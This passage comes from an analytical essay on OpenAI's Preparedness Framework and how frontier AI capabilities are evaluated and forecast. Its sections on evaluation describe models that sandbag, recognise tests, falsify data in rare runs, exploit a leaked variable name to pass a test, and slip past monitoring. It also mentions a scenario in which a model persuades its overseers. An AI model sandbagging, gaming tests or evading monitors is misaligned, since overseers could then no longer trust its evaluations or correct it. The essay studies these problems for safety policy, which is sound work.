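Although these results came too late to show that OpenAI ignored evidence when it made its decision, they show that researchers can measure persuasion and that leading models now exceed the Beta's "medium" level, the persuasiveness of typical human writing or conversation. It is unclear whether the models reach "high", which the Beta defined as the persuasiveness of a "country-wide change agent", because the experiment included no politicians or other national figures. The models were well short of "critical", since only 48 percent of the people who initially opposed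 a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, and giving part of a £1 bonus to charity is a small request.

Under the Beta's rules, a model's persuasion risk level would have affected how OpenAI released and secured it. In one of the Beta's two hypothetical scenarios, a newly trained model scores "high" for persuasion before mitigation. OpenAI delays its release until safeguards reduce the risk to "medium", and protects the weights from groups such as foreign disinformation teams.

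On OpenAI's current criteria, the evidence is mixed. The experiment did not connect persuasion to thousands of deaths or comparable economic damage, and the rapid fading suggests that many effects are reversible. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last, or Mowshowitz's scenario, in which a model persuades the people who could stop it. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and people may respond differently elsewhere.

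The results also weaken OpenAI's argument that society should provide the remedy. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so Hackenburg and colleagues argue that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the models than on audiences. They also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, which suggests that provenance standards alone may not help much. This evidence is a good reason to make persuasion a Research Category, though it is not enough to make it a Tracked Category under the five criteria. Researchers can already measure the ability, but they lack an account of when it would cause severe harm.

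### Dangers that nobody can measure yet

Under the measurable criterion, a developer can leave a danger off its list because nobody has built a good test for it. The danger may be just as great as those on the list, but the developer can't tell how close a model is to posing it. The criterion also gives companies a reason to put little effort into difficult tests, since without a good test they can avoid tracking the danger and taking on the duties that come with it.

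Mowshowitz made a similar objection to the treatment of autonomy. OpenAI judged its scenarios for long-range autonomy and self-replication too immature for full tracking. He replied that autonomy was emerging rapidly and cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were already close to self-replication. More generally, he thought it was a mistake to defend only against dangers that someone could describe in detail. He preferred the Beta's approach of treating unknown unknowns as a category of threat. Under version 2, OpenAI reviews its list periodically or when it learns something significant, so a danger has to become known before it can be added.

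The argument for requiring a capability to be measurable is that a duty needs a clear starting point. If OpenAI promised to stop development once a model became dangerously autonomous, but had no way to measure autonomy, its staff could argue indefinitely about whether that had happened. The company might never act, or it might stop work on harmless models. Tracking a capability that no one can measure would also take specialists away from dangers they can already test for. These problems justify waiting for a test before setting a fixed threshold, but not ignoring the danger in the meantime.

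Research Categories are meant to cover that period. For each one, OpenAI promises to develop its account of the threat, improve measurement methods, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework.

Some Research Categories can affect what OpenAI does even before they have their own thresholds. If a model might be deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), OpenAI can use a cautious upper estimate of its ability. If a model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category also has the ability or tendency to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must account for that in its case for releasing the model. For nuclear and radiological threats, the company would consult the US government and strengthen its safeguards.

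This closes part of the gap, but OpenAI describes these measures only as "potential" responses, and several apply only when a model has already reached High or Critical in another category. OpenAI has set no deadline for having a working test for each Research Category, and no rule requires it to test every new model for these abilities. For autonomous replication, the planned response is just to make it a Tracked Category. Persuasion and unknown unknowns get even less attention because neither is a Research Category.

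A more general measure might catch some of what a list leaves out. In November 2026, according to the news site Anews, OpenAI proposed common benchmarks for developers that would combine other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Better prediction could be a sign that a model is gaining abilities that nobody has thought to test. But it would not identify the new ability or show which safeguards to build, so developers would still need a list of specific dangers.

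## Evaluating: deciding whether a threshold has been reached

After choosing which capabilities to watch, a developer has to find out whether a particular model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, is reached when a model can meaningfully help novices (people with only a basic technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. Testing this directly would require novices to build weapons, so testers measure safer proxies instead, and someone then has to judge what the results imply about the danger.

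### From a written threshold to a decision

Evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm, how they would do it, and what stops them today. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies laboratory skill as one of a novice's main obstacles. This skill includes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and rarely write down, and troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed.

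OpenAI then needs a proxy, a harmless task that draws on the same ability as the dangerous one. For the High threshold in biology, it uses four sets of questions about laboratory problems. For one set, scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in their own labs, introduced realistic mistakes, and asked what had gone wrong. The procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorized them. For AI self-improvement, one proxy tests whether the model can fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve.

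The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. In version 2, OpenAI tries to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model. It uses the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and helps it work through long tasks. It also tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a refusal hides an ability without removing it. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers should also retrain the model for the task, as an attacker could.

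OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance. A score above it suggests that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Fixing the number beforehand makes it harder for staff to explain away an unwelcome result. For the four High tests it ran on Astra, OpenAI based these thresholds on the results of experts who had taken the same tests. On three of them, the indicative threshold was roughly the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. On the tacit knowledge test, it was a consensus score based on the experts' most common answers.

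| Test for the High threshold in biology | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

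OpenAI included the last column because it had trained Astra to refuse some of these questions. Counting every refusal as correct gives a cautious upper figure, and it changes the result of the tacit knowledge test. The two scores on that test are equivalent to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Without refusals, Astra might have scored anywhere from 63 to 90 percent, a range that includes the 80 percent threshold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method Astra would have scored about 86 percent (38 of 44), which is above the threshold. Testing a version of the model that did not refuse would show more reliably than either adjustment whether Astra reaches the threshold.

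The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews. Under version 2, the group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgement that considers how sound the tests were, so no fixed number of high scores determines the outcome. Three of Astra's four adjusted scores were above their indicative thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. It also noted that two of the tests might have become too easy to be informative.

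When the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive". This might be an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model, an assessment by an outside organisation, or a study in a real laboratory. OpenAI separated deep dives from automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. But if every automated score is below its indicative threshold, the group may decide without a deep dive. A dangerous model could therefore receive the least scrutiny if the automated tests underestimate its capabilities.

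### Why a score is a lower bound

OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because the result shows only what the model achieved with the prompts and tools testers had at the time. Users may later find better prompts, and engineers may build better tools, so a model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. OpenAI therefore promises to follow new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. It also requires a new assessment if a major change, such as letting customers retrain the model, makes the old report out of date.

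Counting every refusal as correct accounts for any ability the refusals may have hidden. The resulting score is still not a full upper bound on the model's capability, because better prompting might have corrected some of its wrong answers.

Better elicitation can have a large effect. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. On some of these tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. The audit also cites Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, which observed that models often fail a task without tools but succeed with a better setup. METR's result is two years old and covers only certain tasks, so the effect may be smaller or larger for current models. It still suggests that a developer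 who tests a new model with old tools could miss a gain larger than the one from the new model itself.

Testing only a version of a model that does not refuse can underestimate the model's capabilities. OpenAI ran both the ordinary Astra and a non-refusing version on three new tests for the Critical threshold in biology. The non-refusing version did better on two tests and worse on the third, which involved predicting how small changes to a protein affect its function. For that test, OpenAI reported the better of the two results in its summary, which is sensible when each result is only a lower bound on capability.

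How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers on whether they could justify that their elicitation matched what likely attackers would attempt. One developer's framework scored 75 percent on this criterion. It linked elicitation effort to attackers' resources and listed some techniques, but did not specify what those resources were or how much computing power the developer would use for retraining. Those details matter because a lone novice and a government agency could get very different results from the same model.

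### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

It is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because one genuine success proves that the model can do the task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers used the wrong prompt, too few tools or too few attempts.

Suppose that testers give a model 30 independent runs at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If the chance of success on each run is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a streak would happen only 5 percent of the time:

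(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The testers can therefore rule out a success rate much above 10 percent per run, but not one just below it. If the true rate were 9.5 percent, an attacker who made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.095)^50 ≈ 0.993

The bound is only the highest rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, so the true rate could be zero. More runs lower the bound slowly.

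| Runs without a success | 95% upper bound per run | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

To be confident that 50 attempts would probably all fail, testers need to see thousands of failures, and each run of an agentic task can take hours. Even 3,000 runs would bound the success rate only for the setup tested. A better prompt or tool could raise that rate, and testers wouldn't find this out by running the old setup more times.

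A 10 percent bound is more worrying when attempts are easy to repeat. A failed cyberattack may take little time or effort, and the attacker can often tell at once when an attempt has worked. An attempt in a biology lab can take weeks and use up scarce materials, so a novice may not be able to make 50 attempts.

Rare behaviour creates the same problem. In one test that OpenAI describes, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who ran it only 30 times would have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing this even once, and would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95 percent chance.

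Small tests also leave doubt about scores that fall below an indicative threshold. On the questions about published lab procedures, Astra's adjusted score of 45.4 percent represents 49 correct or refused answers out of 108. If the questions are a fair sample of such problems, the 95 percent range for Astra's underlying score runs from about 36 to 55 percent. That range just includes the indicative threshold of 54 percent, which came from only 19 scientists. The result, Astra's only apparent failure on a High test in biology, is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

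As Karnofsky's point about weak models implies, developers can rule out a danger more convincingly when a model fails a task easier than the real one. In the protein test, for example, the protein is well studied, and the model receives measured results for about half of the changes before it predicts the rest. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited ability to help with the harder problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, Astra's best score was 0.40, below the indicative threshold of 0.60. It also fell short on the other three tests for the Critical threshold in biology, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in that domain. OpenAI acknowledged that setting thresholds for these tests was difficult. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and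 expects to revise them.

Successes need checking too. In one of OpenAI's older protein tests, some early versions of the model could infer from a variable name in the test software how many of the five candidates in each question were correct. OpenAI found the flaw by examining records of the model's work and has since retired the test.

Cybersecurity tests can resemble the real danger much more closely, because testers can ask a model to break into real software under controlled conditions. In August 2026, serious doubt was enough for OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but designating the model Critical in September required evidence of the ability itself.

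### What novices achieved in a laboratory

OpenAI's biology tests are based on the assumption that a model that answers expert questions well can also help a novice do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in the largest randomized trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

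For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to detect dangerous requests. The staff assessing the results did not know which participants had used AI.

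The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance could produce. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, though a benefit was more likely. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

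The trial shows how hard it is to rule out an effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The main result is therefore poor evidence that AI gave no help, although the combined estimate makes a very large average benefit on individual tasks unlikely.

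Novices may have gained less than the models' test scores suggested because they could not tell good answers from bad ones. In one task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though the models could have examined photographs of their work. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would not have closed the gap. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn some manual skills best by watching.

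These results are closely relevant to OpenAI's High threshold, because internet access without AI is fairly similar to the threshold's 2021 baseline. The trial suggests that high scores on biology tests overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a novice in practice. The implications for a real attacker are less clear. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so a complete project would be harder. But a determined attacker might have more time and use AI more skilfully, and models have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

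The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure before the work began.

### Models that recognize a test

Results are also less informative if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually look for it in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 percent.

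Apollo Research used six artificial scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage. OpenAI instead replayed 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two evaluations are too different to compare directly, but the gap between their results suggests that models find realistic tasks harder to recognize as tests. In both evaluations, awareness was more common in the newer model.

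Evaluation awareness mainly weakens tests of propensity, because a model that behaves well when it recognizes a test may not behave well elsewhere. Apollo Research, which had only three days, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. To reduce this problem, OpenAI excluded every coding task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious warnings than its predecessor, compared with 53 percent fewer across all tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

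Evaluation awareness affects other developers' models as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of it in Claude Opus 4.8, though these seemed to have only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

For tests of capability, the greater concern is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when told to, and that the company's monitoring often missed it. It concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra has this ability, not that it tends to use it. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Claude Opus 5 in use within the company, but this result depends on how well the monitoring detects sandbagging.

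Sandbagging can lower a model's score but cannot produce a genuine success, so it weakens only the evidence that a model is safe. Under version 2, OpenAI can look for elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging instead of relying on a cautious upper estimate of the model's capability. That estimate requires someone to decide how much to add to the score, and nobody will know to add anything if the monitors have missed the sandbagging.

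### Whether the tests can support decisions

These weaknesses invite criticism of using such tests to decide whether a company may release a powerful model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of version 2, found that the new version explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But the review raised moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity. It also objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify a level of assurance, which made the framework a weak commitment.

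OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision, meaning few false alarms, and high recall, meaning few missed dangers, but its description of the tests gives no target for either. Recall would be hard to measure anyway, because testers would need a set of models they already knew to be dangerous.

A developer can lean towards caution when a test is uncertain, for example by counting refusals as correct answers or by treating a threshold as crossed when tests cannot rule it out. But if novices gain as little from current models as they did in the 2025 trial, OpenAI's High safeguards in biology may be unnecessary. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion about Astra.

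Outside testers can find errors that a developer has missed or would rather not find. SecureBio ran its own virology test on Astra and measured a score of 57.8 percent, excluding refused questions. OpenAI's figures were similar, at 55.8 and 63.1 percent, so the high score probably did not result from OpenAI's methods. But outside testers depend on the developer for time and access. Apollo Research could not see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and had to compare Astra with an older model. Under version 2, OpenAI promises independent capability tests only if it thinks a release warrants them and if they are available and feasible.

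The other reply is that several kinds of evidence together are stronger than any one test. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a shared problem, such as poor elicitation or sandbagging, makes all three miss it, the chance of a miss is at least 10 percent, no matter how many tests with the same weakness the developer adds.

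Evidence is more useful when it comes from methods that fail in different ways. OpenAI's four High tests in biology all consist of questions about laboratory problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. A laboratory trial adds more because it can measure how much good answers help novices, which may be less or more than expected.

The tests are good enough to justify adding safeguards after an alarming result, since a mistake would mainly lead to unnecessary restriction, but they are much weaker grounds for leaving safeguards out when a model is near a threshold. A developer that wants to leave them out should be able to show that the model failed tasks clearly easier than the real one, with elicitation as good as a likely attacker's and enough attempts that even a rare success would probably have appeared.

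## Forecasting from training compute and prediction loss

Months before it has a model to test, a developer knows roughly how much computation training will take. Some forecasters use that figure to estimate how well the finished model will predict text, then try to infer its capabilities from that estimate. Researchers have become good at the first step, but the second is much harder. Safety policies need the second because capability thresholds describe what a model can do.

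### From computation to loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Researchers measure its average error on text it has not seen, which they call cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. A lower loss means better prediction. Using natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and raising that probability to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.11.

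Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation, and researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because text isn't perfectly predictable. The rest of the loss is aC^b, where a sets its size and b, which is negative, sets how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

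If b is −0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 11 percent, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Further cuts are predictable but take far more compute, and a 37 percent cut takes 10,000 times the original amount.

To forecast a large model's loss, a developer trains several small models, measures their losses, finds the values of a, b and c that fit them best, and puts the compute planned for the large model into the formula. The small models have to use the same training method as the large one, because a better method moves the whole curve. To compare models trained in different ways, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, each unit of compute used with that method counts as three.

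OpenAI described the best-known forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used the result to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run, and the prediction was accurate.

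OpenAI also predicted a score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic checks. For this it used a similar formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. The small models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that small models solve at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no pass rate above zero to extrapolate.

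The trend was misleading on another task, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was wise given the odds after being told how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict, and that it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before training future large models.

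A forecast that starts from compute also needs a good estimate of how much compute developers will use. Each main GPT release had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations in pretraining to continue the pattern. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of that size would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. The company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. The other reason was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

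Anyone who had extended the old trend would have been wrong about the size of GPT-5, and perhaps about its abilities too, because the larger GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people. OpenAI itself may have considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

### Why abilities can appear suddenly

Loss usually falls smoothly, but scores on particular tasks sometimes don't rise smoothly with it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one of the paper's examples, smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely add or subtract, and accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 training operations.

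If dangerous abilities emerge like this, a developer could see several generations of a model fail a test and the next one pass it, with no warning from the earlier results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is correct, so a model can improve steadily at each part and still get almost every complete answer wrong. If an answer has ten independent, equally hard steps, the chance of getting them all right is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

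| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | About 35 |
| 0.9 | 35% | About 3 |

Accuracy per step rises by the same amount each time, but the first rise adds less than 3 percentage points to the success rate and the second adds 32. On a test of 100 such problems, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 would score zero about nine times in ten. A tester would see a model that couldn't do the task, then one that could barely do it, then one that often succeeded.

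When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. Finally, they made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing similar scoring methods.

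This suggests that forecasters can find early signs of an ability by giving partial credit or by running a test thousands of times. But the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for judging the danger, because an attacker who completes only seven of the ten steps of a cyberattack has failed. On that score, success jumps from 2.8 to 35 percent, even if accuracy on each step improves gradually.

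Partial credit also requires testers to know the steps beforehand. This is easy for a sum, where the steps are the digits, but testers may not be able to list the steps of a kind of attack that nobody has carried out. Real steps also vary in difficulty, and a single very hard one can keep a model from completing a task until the model suddenly becomes able to do that step.

Some later evidence suggests that certain abilities do appear only past a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until loss fell below a particular value and then improved, even with smooth scoring methods. Loss may therefore be a better guide to ability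 than compute. But the paper identified these thresholds from existing models, and a forecaster needs to know the threshold for an ability that no model has yet.

### Attempts to predict abilities

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to predict abilities from the test scores of about 100 publicly available models, which avoids training a new series of models for every forecast. Models from different developers gain different amounts of ability from the same compute, so a single law based on compute would fit them badly. But the researchers found that a few underlying factors, such as general ability and skill at reasoning or programming, explained most of the differences in scores.

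Their method has two parts. For a model in family f, such as the various sizes of Llama, each underlying factor S rises with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

Here θ_f and ν_f measure how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. The method then predicts a harder ability from the factors:

score ≈ h / (1 + e^−(w·S + k))

The term w·S is a weighted sum of the factors, k shifts the curve sideways, and h is the highest possible score. The curve is S-shaped, so it stays almost flat near zero, climbs, and levels off near the top. An apparent sudden jump in a chart of a few models can be the steep middle of such a curve. Using this curve, Ruan and colleagues predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

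The method takes few resources, and outsiders can use it without a developer's permission. It is weak when every existing model scores close to zero on a task, because many curves then fit the data equally well but start to rise at very different points. It would therefore work best for a danger that some models can already partly bring about.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the case in which every available model is still guessing. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they gave small models extra training on the task in question, known as fine-tuning, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. More training examples made it appear in even weaker models. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to the case with no extra training to estimate when an ordinary model would gain the ability. They checked the method on four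 standard tests where they already knew when the ability appeared. In some cases, they could predict whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

How much warning that gives depends on how fast a developer scales up. A developer that quadruples its effective compute every year would have about 12 months, which is just enough if it needs 12 months to prepare, as in the earlier example. If it quadruples its effective compute every six months, the warning comes six months too late. Dangerous abilities are also harder to forecast this way because fine-tuning requires worked examples. A developer would have to collect detailed solutions to the tasks it does not want a model to perform, or train on harmless substitutes and hope that the result carries over.

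Researchers disagree about how often such forecasts can be trusted. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls, and found a close fit to a simple, predictable trend only 39 percent of the time. In the other cases, performance might jump, fall, vary erratically or show no trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

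Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues reached a more hopeful result the same year in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted task accuracy directly from the training budget. When they kept the ratio of training data to model size fixed, a simple formula described accuracy well on several popular tests, and it extrapolated better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss. They checked this on models with up to 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

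These findings can be reconciled. A developer can often predict a test result if it controls its own training, changes only the scale, and uses a test on which small models already score above chance. Lourie and colleagues' data covered a wider range of tasks. Dangerous abilities at the frontier are a poor fit for the conditions that allow such predictions, since developers change their methods with every generation and the weaker models usually fail.

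### OpenAI's record of its own losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction loss of its main models since 2022. In the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that this measure is the best guide to where AI is heading. Developers normally keep such figures secret, and he acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

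His argument starts from a simple picture of AI development, in which a model gains its intelligence from pretraining, by learning to predict a very large body of data. In this picture, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) only bring out abilities that the model already has. Individual tests become too easy as models improve, as most of those used for GPT-3 had by the time of GPT-4, but prediction loss remains informative.

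OpenAI measures the loss of base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, held back from training. OpenAI used the same kind of data for its GPT-4 forecast. Pachocki chose this data because OpenAI relies on it most to judge progress in pretraining.

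He connected several values to abilities that appeared at about those levels. The perplexities in the table are e^L, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
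| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The mathematical results impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in a single chat thread, including some to questions its staff had thought about for years. He expects that something similar could happen in AI research, where people have often overlooked simple ideas for a long time. He wrote that models could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as early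 as 2027.

A scaling law fitted to today's training method doesn't account for better methods, so if a model discovers one, lower losses could come much sooner than the law implies. Pachocki also doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep pace, even though AI would speed it up too.

In the range from 0.68 to 0.7, he expects further transformative abilities, but he does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable in this range, and models to recognize more often that someone is testing or training them. Because of this, he proposed that developers agree on common limits to development, based on perplexity and other measurements.

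There is a reasonable case for expecting new abilities in that range. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 is nearly as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and each earlier fall of about that size came with abilities that people considered important. However, this pattern is based on only a handful of data points from one company.

Pachocki also chose the abilities after seeing the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objecting that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki had already largely conceded this, writing that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. This weakens loss as a forecast more than as a measure of past progress. In 2023, when loss was 0.91, a forecaster who knew exactly when it would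 reach 0.76 would still have had no good reason to predict mathematical ability at that value.

A low loss also does not guarantee that what a model writes is true. Google DeepMind researchers made this point in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that predicts text well will also predict common mistakes well. Pachocki himself gives a related caveat, that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.

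### Comparing one model's loss with another's

Two models can predict a text equally well and still have different losses per token if their tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens, split it differently. Suppose two models have the same total error of 200 on a passage. One tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.80 per token. The other splits it into 290 smaller tokens that are easier to predict, which gives 0.69. The second model appears to have entered Pachocki's range for new abilities, although it is no better at prediction than the first.

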